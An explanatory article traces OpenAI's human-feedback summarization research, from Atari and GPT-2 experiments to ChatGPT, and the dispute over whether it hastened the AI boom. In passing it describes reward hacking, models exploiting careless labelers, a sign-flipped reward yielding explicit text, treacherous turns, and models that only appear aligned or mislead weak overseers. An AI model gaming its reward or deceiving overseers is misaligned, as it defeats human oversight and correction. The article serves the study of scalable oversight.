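# OpenAI's summarization research and its part in the making of ChatGPT

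## Training language models on human judgments, and why summaries came first

In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI researchers used people's opinions of summaries to train language models to summarize Reddit posts and then whole books. They were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and summarization was their test case. Some of them then applied the method to the company's commercial models. OpenAI released InstructGPT, which follows written instructions, in early 2022, and the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. People who worry about the dangers of AI have argued ever since over whether this safety research hastened the commercial boom in chatbots.

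### From predicting text to pleasing a reader

A language model begins as a base model. Engineers feed it an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) until it predicts well which piece of text comes next. The resulting model can only continue text plausibly, so anyone who wants it to do a particular job has to present the job as text to continue. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) prompted OpenAI's model GPT-2 to summarize Reddit posts by putting "TL;DR:" after each one. Reddit users write these letters, short for "too long; didn't read", before a short version of their post, so a summary is a likely continuation.

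It worked, but poorly. The researchers checked thirty of these Reddit summaries and found that only six were faithful to the post. In its account of the 2020 project, OpenAI attributed such problems to the training objective, because a model that predicts what a person would write may make up a fact when it is unsure, and will imitate bad writing as readily as good.

The obvious remedy is supervised fine-tuning. Paid labelers write example answers, or researchers find existing ones, such as the TL;DRs that Reddit users wrote. Researchers then train the base model further on these demonstrations until it imitates them. But this training still rewards resemblance to the examples. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) pointed out that it doesn't distinguish between serious errors, such as invented facts, and trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym.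 The model also learns to imitate the poor demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model to produce text that people judge to be good, rather than text that resembles human-written examples. It usually starts from a model that has already had some supervised fine-tuning, and it has three steps.

First, a labeler reads a post and two summaries of it, and picks the better summary. Researchers ask for a choice rather than a score because people score inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and found that good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and that scores drifted as the model changed.

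Next, the researchers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices. It takes a post and a summary and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the model until the summary the labeler picked usually gets the higher score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares such scores to Elo ratings in chess. The gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer one output to the other, just as the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

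The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, which researchers at this stage call the policy, writes a summary, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring text more likely. The cycle repeats with another post. This saves money because no labeler has to look at the summaries. In the 2019 experiments, two million practice outputs required at most 60,000 human choices.

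The reward model only approximates the labelers' preferences, though, and it is unreliable on text unlike its training data. A policy that drifts far enough from the model it started as can produce nonsense that scores well. So researchers subtract a penalty, called the KL penalty, that grows as the policy's output diverges from the original model's. When Ziegler and colleagues left the penalty out of a run that rewarded cheerful prose, the policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

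### Scalable oversight

All of this depends on labelers being able to tell which answer is better, and to do so cheaply enough to be asked thousands of times. The researchers' long-term worry was about tasks where labelers can't do this, a problem they call scalable oversight.

Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and two colleagues described this problem early on in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its owner wants the office to be clean enough to please them even after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody has time to inspect it that closely after every training trial. The trainer therefore uses a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained on that signal is rewarded as much for hiding dirt as for removing it.

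Cost is not the only problem with human judgments. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, adds that some outputs are too complex for people to judge well, such as complicated computer code and summaries of books. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said that RLHF in its plain form needs the person in charge to be able to recognize which of two attempts is better. If an AI drafts an infrastructure bill, it is very hard for anyone to say which of two drafts would turn out better, and they may have wanted the AI's help with that very question.

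Geoffrey Irving (2019) warned in the talk slides *Safety at OpenAI* that direct human feedback might break down once AI systems pass human level, because the value people expect from an action could differ from its real value. He proposed two ways for AI systems to help with the supervision. In amplification, a person scoring an answer first asks the AI smaller questions and uses its replies. In debate, two AI systems argue, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful thing.

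These schemes were the real goal, but both depend on human judgments, which are slow and expensive to collect. There is little point in improving those judgments until someone knows how to train a language model on a limited number of them. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Christiano talked to thought that training on such expensive judgments was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong afterwards. Christiano wanted a working example, partly to build on and partly to get others interested in fixing its flaws.

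That is a good argument for building such a system once, but a weaker one for refining the method until it is fit for a product, which the team also did. The harder problem, scalable oversight, is still unsolved. Irving, now chief scientist of the research organization Resolution, told 80,000 Hours in a recent interview that it is part of the leading labs' plans, but that none of the methods in use definitely works at scale.

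### Games, robots and a failed prototype

The working example came in June 2017 from Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind. Reinforcement learning at the time worked best where a program could read off a score, as in a video game. The researchers hid the score from their programs, which played seven Atari games and attempted eight simulated robotics tasks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked better. Christiano had considered simulating the human judgments, but Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real people would make a more convincing case.

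On the robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons came close to matching ordinary training on the true score. The games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were less consistent. In Q*bert, the program never learned to beat the first level. In the most telling test, which had no score, the researchers used 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips in less than an hour, though nobody had an obvious formula for the movement. They calculated that an Atari run with 5,000 comparisons cost about $25 in computing and $36 in human labor at the US minimum wage. Human judgment was evidently affordable, at least when each judgment took a few seconds.

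Christiano and colleagues credited the idea to a long line of academic work on learning from ratings and rankings, and said their algorithm followed the same basic approach as papers by Riad Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to apply it at a larger scale. They also found that when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the program learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. They concluded that they needed to keep collecting comparisons as the program changed.

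Christiano planned to go straight on to language and to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, a colleague who worked on language models. It used LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads a text piece by piece and keeps a running memory. The transformer, the design behind the GPT models, had not yet appeared. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Much the same method had just worked on robots, so the problem was probably the language models, and the project had to wait for better ones.

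Meanwhile, work on games continued. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained programs on expert demonstrations as well as comparisons, which the summarization work would later do too. Combining the two beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. It also led to some reward hacking, where a program earns a high score through a trick its trainers did not want.

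Irving had joined OpenAI in mid-2017, more convinced than Christiano that language was the domain to study. In 2018 he started a larger team to fine-tune language models. By April 2019 this was the Reflection team, one of OpenAI's four safety teams. Its name referred to answers that people would endorse "after reflection". The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was working on GPT-2 at the same time.

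### The smart copiers of 2019

The team's first RLHF paper, by Ziegler and colleagues, appeared in September 2019. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labelers hired through the data company Scale AI chose the best of four outputs. For two easy tasks, continuing a passage of fiction cheerfully or with vivid description, 5,000 choices were enough. Labelers preferred the tuned model to the original 88% of the time on the cheerful task and 86% on the descriptive one.

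Training on summaries took 60,000 human choices and produced models that Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers". The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time with Reddit posts and 98% with news articles. They copied selectively, beginning with the post's first three words in 28% of cases, but in only 0.2% when the post opened with "hi", "okay" or something similar.

Labelers preferred the copied summaries to ones people had written 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news, though they slightly preferred the output of a trivial program that copied the first three sentences. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked thirty Reddit summaries from each model, 26 of the copying model's were accurate, compared with 8 from the model with supervised fine-tuning alone, because that model paraphrased badly.

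Part of the explanation is that the instructions told labelers to penalize false statements and did not mention copying. That cannot explain why labelers rated the human-written summaries poorly, since the researchers found those summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the researchers suggested that labelers who wanted to work fast had simply selected summaries that copied. The agreement rates are consistent with this. Given four Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same one about 61% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A researcher and a labeler agreed only 38% or 46% of the time (the paper's appendix and main text differ).

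So the optimization had worked, and the problem was the human judgments. The labelers had the article and could have read it. Their failure on such an easy task should worry anyone who hopes to oversee harder ones.

Ziegler and colleagues blamed poor data quality, which they traced to the pace of collection. They gathered choices continuously while the policy trained, as the 2017 work had recommended, with about half an hour between a summary and its label. They often discovered careless labeling only after a run had finished, so they decided to collect in batches next time. One accident showed that the method optimizes whatever reward it is given. A programming error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions had told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that kind of text, still in natural language, while the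 researchers slept.

The researchers gave two reasons for continuing this work. Methods such as debate would have to use human language, so training language models on human judgments was a step toward them. They also expected human feedback to make models more capable, and specifically mentioned dialogue, where the goal is hard to define without the human participant. They had therefore recognized the method's use for chatbots three years before ChatGPT, although their paper contains no plan for a product.

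### Why summaries again

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. The team went back to summaries, this time training only on Reddit posts.

A good summary is hard to define by formula. ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one a person wrote, and it matches human opinion poorly. But a person can grade a summary by reading the post it summarizes. Stiennon and colleagues remarked that when a summarizer makes things up, the mistake is fairly harmless and easy to spot, but they expected stronger systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes. More immediately, OpenAI also wanted to see whether human feedback could improve its models on useful tasks.

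The team also had a specific fault to fix after its failure in 2019. It began sending labelers work in batches, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and paid them by the hour so that they earned no more by rushing. It chose Reddit posts over news articles for a similar reason. Labelers like news summaries that copy an article's opening sentences, but copying the opening of a Reddit post works poorly, so a model has to do more than copy.

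When a text is long enough, labelers can no longer judge summaries of it well, and this became important in 2021. The 2020 experiment tested the method on summaries people could judge, because labelers could read every post. Only the book experiment had people judge summaries of texts they had not read.

### Timeline

- June 2017: Christiano and colleagues train Atari players and simulated robots from human comparisons.
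- Mid-2017: Christiano and Radford try the method on LSTM language models and set the prototype aside. Irving joins OpenAI.
- 2018: Irving starts a larger team to fine-tune language models. In November, Ibarz and colleagues combine demonstrations with comparisons on Atari games.
- September 2019: Ziegler and colleagues apply the method to GPT-2 and get "smart copiers".
- September 2020: Stiennon and colleagues publish the Reddit summaries, which labelers prefer to those the posters wrote.
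- Start of 2021: Christiano leaves OpenAI, and Jan Leike takes over the team.
- September 2021: OpenAI researchers publish summaries of whole books, which their model builds up from summaries of short passages.
- Early 2022: OpenAI releases InstructGPT, a version of its model GPT-3 that it has trained with RLHF to follow instructions.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

### The question in dispute

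The order of these events is clear, but people disagree about what would have happened without the research in the middle of the list. OpenAI or a competitor might have released an equally popular chatbot at about the same time, either by imitating good demonstrations or by working out RLHF for itself once there was money in it. Or a safety team may have removed an obstacle that would otherwise have delayed the industry. In that case, the remaining questions are how much time the industry gained and whether the work on oversight gained enough in return to justify it.

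## The case that this research brought the chatbot boom forward

In early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano published a defense of his work on RLHF, in which he wrote that the method was not yet very important to anyone's profits. Oliver Habryka, who runs the Berkeley nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that he was very confused by this. As far as he could tell, RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and ChatGPT was the most successful AI product to date. If he was right, people worried about the dangers of AI had developed the method that started the boom. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of new investment would.

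Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, sides with Habryka and goes further. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, calls ChatGPT's launch "one of the most acceleratory events in the history of AI". He criticizes safety researchers for repeatedly excusing work that sped up AI on the assumption that someone else would have done it anyway, though he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world.

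Some steps in the argument concern what happened and can be checked against records or by experiment. The conclusion also depends heavily on steps about what would have happened without the research.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 was hard to sell because it was hard to steer and said embarrassing things | Factual | Who paid to use it, and for what |
| RLHF removed much of that obstacle | Factual | Comparisons of similar models with and without RLHF |
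| Simpler methods, such as imitating good conversations, would not have removed it | Counterfactual | Chatbots that companies trained without RLHF |
| Nobody else would have had RLHF ready as early | Counterfactual | Who else was building it, and where they had learned it |
| ChatGPT set Google and Microsoft racing, and drew in money and new companies | Factual | Company decisions and investment after November 2022 |
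| A later race would have been safer and easier to regulate | Counterfactual | Hard to test, since it depends on what people would have done with the time |

### What kept GPT-3 from the general public

A base model continues whatever text it receives, which can cause problems when anyone can supply the text. Ngo recalls that OpenAI's early work on product safeguards began with users who got its models to write pornography, some of it about children, particularly through the text-adventure game AI Dungeon. Habryka thought that controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Irving told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that his team had also struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions.

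Still, GPT-3 and models like it did sell. Christiano pointed out to Habryka that applications built on language models were making hundreds of millions of dollars, and that investors were valuing some of the startups behind them at a billion or more. OpenAI had designed its early service for developers, who could write careful prompts and filter the results. But companies lacked a model that they could release under their own name for anyone to talk to.

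Habryka thought RLHF suited this job because it was flexible. He expected that producing good examples for a model to imitate would take much more work and give a company less control over details such as which remarks the model avoids. Another participant in the exchange guessed that the two methods produce similarly good answers, but that RLHF prevents more bad ones. That could matter a great deal commercially even if the average difference is small, because some users will look for a chatbot's worst answers, and a company has to consider those when deciding whether to release it. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose behavior alarmed users in February 2023, as an example of what happens without RLHF.

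Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, came to a similar view from experience. He had expected RLHF to be too easy a solution for Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, but it worked. "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot," he later said, as quoted by Ngo. The commercial promise was also visible to outsiders before ChatGPT. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a short online note written soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities. The note reported that a model with 1.3 billion parameters had performed as well as one with 175 billion.

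Habryka's claim that RLHF was nearly the only difference is too strong. OpenAI had also improved the underlying model since GPT-3, and it offered ChatGPT free, in a chat window that anybody could use. His case could still hold if those changes would not have been enough without RLHF.

### The warning about a bottleneck

Habryka said he had seen the danger beforehand and had been telling people for two years that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks". If models are already capable but too unruly to sell, work on making them behave can raise revenue, and so speed up the industry, more than the same amount of work on making them more capable. He said that people's opinion of RLHF research in those conversations depended mainly on whether they accepted this argument.

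Habryka also recalled that Christiano had thought such a large effect quite unlikely, though he said he might be misremembering the details. In his recollection, Christiano argued mostly that if the lack of RLHF were holding the industry back, researchers who wanted to advance capabilities would already be working on it, and they weren't. Christiano described his old position differently, though he could easily have held both views. He said that somebody was always going to do RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that he had wanted it done earlier so that safety researchers could start on the next problem.

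The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks. Christiano recalled that most researchers had at first avoided human feedback because they thought it impractical. Their avoidance is not evidence about how useful the method would be if it worked.

It is harder to establish how clearly anyone predicted the commercial effect. The main evidence is Habryka's memory, although he said that some of the arguments took place online. Other critics did object to RLHF before ChatGPT. In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth called all of OpenAI's RLHF research "basically capabilities work". But he was mostly worried that the method rewards a model for hiding its faults. He later apologized for accusing the team of supporting alignment in words only.

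### Larger models to practice on

The safety research also contributed to the boom by giving OpenAI a safety argument for building bigger models. Researchers who want to train a model on human judgments need one good enough to make the judgments worthwhile. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". Irving similarly recalled that when the team had trouble with instructions, it decided to make the language models stronger.

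According to Ngo, Amodei justified moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and GPT-3 in significant part by its value for alignment research, and he led the effort to scale GPT-3's training to 10,000 graphics processors. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby calls the scaling of GPT-2 "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race" and attributes it to Amodei, Irving and Christiano. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported the scaling.

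Christiano nevertheless finds this a better criticism than the one about RLHF. In his reply to Habryka, he wrote that the big argument for a negative impact was that safety-motivated people had helped to train language models at all. This criticism applies more to OpenAI's safety staff than to the summarization research, which used models the company was also building for other reasons.

### Who else was doing it

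Habryka did not think that RLHF would have arrived when it did without the safety team. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (the gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens his argument), and that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system in that time except Anthropic. He did not count Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

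Ngo had overlooked Sparrow, which DeepMind trained with RLHF in 2022, but its history fits his argument fairly well. Irving led the project after leaving OpenAI for DeepMind, where he had also helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model. Before he arrived, DeepMind had paid relatively little attention to GPT-2, and Hassabis doubted that a system could get very far from language alone, without experience of the world. Ngo concludes that the "someone else" who would supposedly have built a chatbot anyway was in practice another safety researcher using the same excuse.

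This is one of the strongest points on Habryka's side. But it is evidence about who was first, and those who are first often have competitors a year behind. Other researchers also had less reason to work out the method themselves once OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all had people who knew it.

### From one product to a race

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its launch, and said they could not recall a consumer internet application growing faster. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he read this. By then, Microsoft, which was backing OpenAI, and Google were competing openly over chatbots.

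Habryka worried more about the new competitors than about the lost time. The leading AI labs had been quite independent until then, and he considered them more careful than corporations the size of Google or Microsoft. He thought that regulation would be much harder to start with both corporations committed to AI.

That last step is the most speculative, and another participant in the exchange argued the opposite. Large companies sometimes welcome rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals can't. A sudden run of startling products might also frighten the public into supporting regulation and taking the more extreme risks seriously. Both effects could easily be real, and the critics have no good way to show which is larger.

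The boom has grown enormously since that exchange. According to figures Ngo cites, investment in AI accounted for 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and the capital spending of five technology companies exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. At that scale, bringing the boom forward even slightly could have large effects, but the figures don't show how much of it would have happened without the research.

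### Leaving RLHF to the product teams

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* argues that RLHF has undergone "capabilities capture" (its contribution to capabilities has become more prominent than its contribution to safety) instead of leading to sturdier alignment techniques. An essay in the magazine Reboot argues more bluntly that alignment researchers have been solving the old problem of building a product people will pay for, and that this creates the conditions they fear.

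Some critics conclude that safety researchers should not have worked on RLHF. They argue that a company can't sell a model until it does roughly what customers want, so product teams would eventually train models on human judgments even if nobody were worried about extinction. The few safety researchers could have spent those years on failures that human judgments won't fix, such as a model that learns to win approval instead of doing what people want. One early proponent of this argument admitted to not having thought about it enough to believe it. By mid-2022, even one defender of the original research was advising safety researchers not to spend much more time refining plain human feedback.

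A commenter called Raemon gave a more developed version in reply to Ngo's essay in 2026, arguing that companies fix the problems they can see. Solving such a problem early doesn't give anyone more time to benefit from the solution, because the industry then moves on early too, and the dangerous stage arrives sooner by the same amount. People therefore have less time beforehand to think about problems that are harder to see and less profitable to solve. For this reason, Raemon assumes by default that commercially useful safety work is "probably worse than useless", unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

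Another commenter objected that this only works if the world will stop and wait until a visible problem has been solved. A company may notice a fault and spend money on it without coming close to stopping. The objection does not refute the weaker claim that safety researchers make less difference when they work on faults that companies will notice anyway.

The premise that companies will do this work themselves has some support. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Some safety researchers want to use those incentives. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, urged his colleagues to make safety techniques so effective that they become a competitive advantage. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight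 team, told Ngo that alignment progress will inevitably speed up commercialization, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He did not think this settled whether the work was worth doing. Avoiding all work that might help a product would rule out a great deal of safety research.

The advice to leave RLHF to product teams is also hard to reconcile with the charge that the research sped up the industry. If those teams would have developed RLHF just as soon, the safety researchers wasted some effort but accelerated very little, and if the teams would never have developed it, there was nobody to leave it to. One critic put a version of this dilemma to Christiano, in which the research was either redundant or harmful. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter even when it would have happened eventually, and that any harm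 had to be weighed against the benefits. The two criticisms can both be right if product teams would have developed RLHF on their own, but only after a delay long enough to matter.

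## The case that it changed little and was worth doing

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, stood by the work he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He thought it had made the harder problems of oversight easier to study and had sped up the industry very little. In a footnote added long afterwards, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He wrote that it would be wrong to dismiss this as unimportant, but he claimed that the benefits were larger.

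### Basic methods first

Christiano expects the simplest workable way of aligning AI to rely on human judgment. People, perhaps with help from AI, would rate a system's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and train it toward the actions they rate highly. He held this view as early as 2015, but he also expected simple versions to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and because a system might behave well until it could do serious harm, then act too fast for anyone to stop it. Alignment researchers call the second problem a treacherous turn.

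Christiano had several reasons for building the simple version anyway. Someone who wants to study treacherous turns has to convince colleagues that RLHF won't prevent them. That is hard if nobody has built RLHF or seen a treacherous turn, and harder if existing models have plenty of ordinary faults that RLHF would fix. Once a system exists, researchers can look for the failures they predicted. Christiano thinks the safety community takes weak arguments about such failures too seriously. He also thinks that a lot of older alignment research dealt with problems that RLHF solves, and that much of it was necessary only if learning from human judgments proved far too expensive, which researchers could find out by building RLHF.

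More ambitious schemes such as debate and recursive reward modeling need the same parts as RLHF, because they too have to learn a reward from a judge whose time is expensive. In recursive reward modeling, people who can't judge a task unaided first train AI assistants to do smaller, easier parts of the judging. To assess an AI's economic plan, for example, they might train one assistant to check its figures and another to find its hidden assumptions. Another defender of the research added that plain human feedback gives researchers a realistic baseline, which they need to tell whether a cleverer scheme is any better.

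Christiano's remaining reason is that people learn to build things by building them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work in practice. Christiano replies that some of these plans are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that engineers can get complicated things working in small steps. He worries that an alignment community that avoided any work that would make AI useful might do no engineering at all, and would then struggle to put a solution into practice if it found one.

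These are good reasons, but they depend on the general approach working. Christiano accepts that if training on human judgments is a dead end, most of the benefits he claims aren't real. He doubts that it is, because most of the arguments for failure apply to systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He thinks the existing arguments might justify a 50% probability of AI systems only pretending to be aligned, but not 90%. Readers who start closer to 90% will find little to persuade them in this half of his defense.

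The reasons also depend on timing, and Christiano himself raised the best objection on that point. He wrote in the comments under his post that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and task decomposition to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. The team could have let somebody else develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on ideas that suit small models. He had wanted RLHF done early so that researchers could move on to the next problem, but much of that work had to wait for larger models anyway.

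### How much credit a method can take

Christiano argued in January 2023 that the research had done little harm, partly because RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line". He wrote that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it anyway. On this view, the research made little difference early on or in the long run. The argument is weaker for the period in between, when the method has become valuable but only those who started early have it ready.

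Christiano also offered a general reason to expect small effects. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each additional person in a crowded field adds less than the one before. That is a reasonable starting assumption, though he allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn it. It fits this case badly because the field wasn't crowded. By his own account, most researchers had written off training on human judgments as impractical.

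Christiano argued at greater length with Habryka over the $10 billion estimate, and they ended closer to agreement than they began. Christiano first objected that Habryka was giving ChatGPT an impossibly large share of the credit. He argued that OpenAI's existence, the transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest and many other things had also affected spending on AI, and that if each received that much credit, the total would far exceed the variation in spending to be explained.

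Habryka then explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree to an increase of 2–5%. He also corrected his own arithmetic in Habryka's favor, which left room for many causes as large as the one Habryka had proposed. Independent influences partly cancel out, so a hundred of them could each move investment up or down by $10 billion while the total typically moved by only $100 billion.

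Habryka and Christiano still disagreed about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's impact. Habryka credited it with at least half, while Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

### The chat window

Christiano pointed to causes of the boom other than RLHF. OpenAI had built ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, whereas its earlier service was for developers, and had made it much easier to try. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become, so they were astonished. He thought they would have noticed before long anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He accepted that one could reasonably call the release of ChatGPT a very destructive decision, but that decision was separate from the research behind one of its training methods.

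A commenter made the same case more bluntly in a LessWrong thread about how to discuss reasons why human-level AI might not be near. The commenter thought the race began because ChatGPT's interface was much more intuitive than the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying its models. Developers already had access to instruction-following versions of GPT-3.5, but these had not become as popular. Training a base model to follow instructions without reinforcement learning was also an obvious commercial idea, and several groups were working on it around the same time as InstructGPT.

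The earlier models did not become popular, which is good evidence that a capable model is not enough. It is weaker evidence about RLHF, because OpenAI had trained at least one of them, text-davinci-002, without reinforcement learning. With ChatGPT, the public therefore got a new interface and a differently trained model at the same time. Some people who had used both models noticed differences beyond the interface. One had tried to get convincing dialogue out of text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Another found the two about equally convenient and thought the major change was that ChatGPT kept track of a conversation for longer, but doubted that RLHF was the reason.

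A bigger problem with treating the interface and RLHF as rival explanations is that a company can offer the public a chat window only if it is willing to answer for what the model writes. Nielsen (2023), a scientist at the Astera Institute, uses the example of Tay in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot, in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, Nielsen writes, newspapers would still be giving AI only brief notices on their inside pages. He admires Christiano's essay but thinks it only partly addresses how much the work will hasten dangerous AI. The Tay example shows that ChatGPT needed good behavior as well as a good interface. It doesn't show that only RLHF could have produced that behavior, so it doesn't refute Christiano's claim about imitation.

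### Whether a delay would have helped

Christiano also argued that holding back RLHF would have gained little even if it had slowed the industry. Without RLHF, language models would have been clumsier to use and people would have underestimated them for longer. Companies would have spent less on them until somebody found out what they could do, and spending would then have risen faster, from a lower starting point. Alignment researchers call this stored-up potential for sudden progress an overhang. Christiano would much rather have the first AI capable of transforming society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since heavier spending beforehand leaves less room for a sudden jump.

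The timing matters because he expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, since only then can they study realistic cases of a model deceiving its overseers. If so, a month of delay in 2018 was worth less than a month of delay will be at that stage, because few people in 2018 were working to reduce the risk. He concluded that these effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing down.

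ChatGPT's launch is a fair example of the overhang Christiano describes. GPT-3 had existed for more than two years, but most of the public did not know what such models could do. When they found out, a race began within weeks. An earlier, more gradual introduction might have been less of a shock.

The argument has weak steps, though. Even by Christiano's estimate, some of the benefit of a delay remains. The industry also probably wouldn't catch up so completely, because years of lower spending would leave fewer chips, data centers and trained engineers, and a company can't get all of these at once when it changes its mind. Other critics object to his emphasis on the final stretch. They think alignment lacks time for work in which each result depends on the one before, and that a late rush of researchers can't make up for lost years of it.

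Three weeks after Christiano's post, the AI company Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, which disputes the idea that discovering capabilities early is safer. It argues that developers build whatever they already know into the next model, so an early discovery ends up in more powerful systems sooner. Something harmless in GPT-3 may not be harmless in GPT-4, and there is no good theory for predicting this. Conjecture compares each advance to rolling a die that is more heavily weighted against humanity every time. This is a serious objection to using up an overhang on purpose, but it is weaker against RLHF if, as Christiano believes, the method mostly makes existing abilities easier to use.

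More broadly, slowing AI by declining to make it do what people want reminded him of lobbying against improvements to the tax code in the hope that painful taxes would turn the public against new ones. That might be all right for someone who wants lower taxes, he wrote, but would probably be counterproductive for someone who wants taxes to do less damage to society.

He may have conceded more with this analogy than he intended. Many of his critics do want less AI, at least for now, so they resemble the person who wants lower taxes, for whom he admits the tactic might be all right. Most of them also wanted only a few safety researchers to work on something else, which is a much milder request than asking people to lobby against RLHF.

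Christiano would reply that RLHF makes AI more useful without directly adding the capabilities that make it dangerous. That is plausible if the main danger is a system that escapes human control. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, sees the main danger as the power that superhuman AI would give people and how much easier it would make building dangerous technologies. An obedient system is no safer in that respect, and a more useful one may be worse. He thinks practical alignment work poses a dilemma for anyone who takes the risk seriously, because humanity may need it to have any chance of building safe systems, but it also brings dangerous ones closer. He does not conclude that people should avoid the work.

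### Better behavior on the surface

Some critics also complain that RLHF hides faults without curing them. A model trained to avoid answers that look bad may still give bad answers that look fine. Christiano agrees that this can happen but doesn't think it makes the faults harder to study, because researchers can still train models without RLHF. They can also train a model with weak judges, then have stronger judges look for what the weak ones missed, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. Christiano also doubts that visible faults would have pushed companies to find deeper solutions, since the companies would probably have patched the faults some other way.

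He was less sure whether RLHF is riskier than imitation when the resulting models are equally useful. He thought it probably wasn't and that any difference was small, but he called the question complicated and said it needed experiments. He added that if RLHF does carry special risks, people are far more likely to avoid them by understanding them than by hoping nobody thinks of the method.

### What Christiano concedes

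Christiano does not defend all RLHF research. He rejects the "vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment, and wants each project to explain which important failure it would help with. He would welcome work on training models to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the answer and there is no other way to check it. He also wants more work on failures too rare or too harmful to learn from after release, and on models that seem to have information they don't give their users. The LessWrong commenter who credited the interface was harsher, and saw little value for alignment in RLHF work after the first few papers. In this commenter's view, a paper that only halved the data RLHF needs would basically be a capabilities paper.

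The 2021 book experiment, in which people judged summaries of texts they had not read, is easier to justify by Christiano's test than the 2020 Reddit experiment. The Reddit experiment's value for alignment comes mostly from what it later made possible.

His other concession concerns the language models themselves. He told Habryka that the big argument for a negative impact was that safety-minded people had helped to train them. He was not conceding that the harm outweighed the good. He said he disagreed with his critics about nearly all of these judgments, but found this "a more interesting disagreement".

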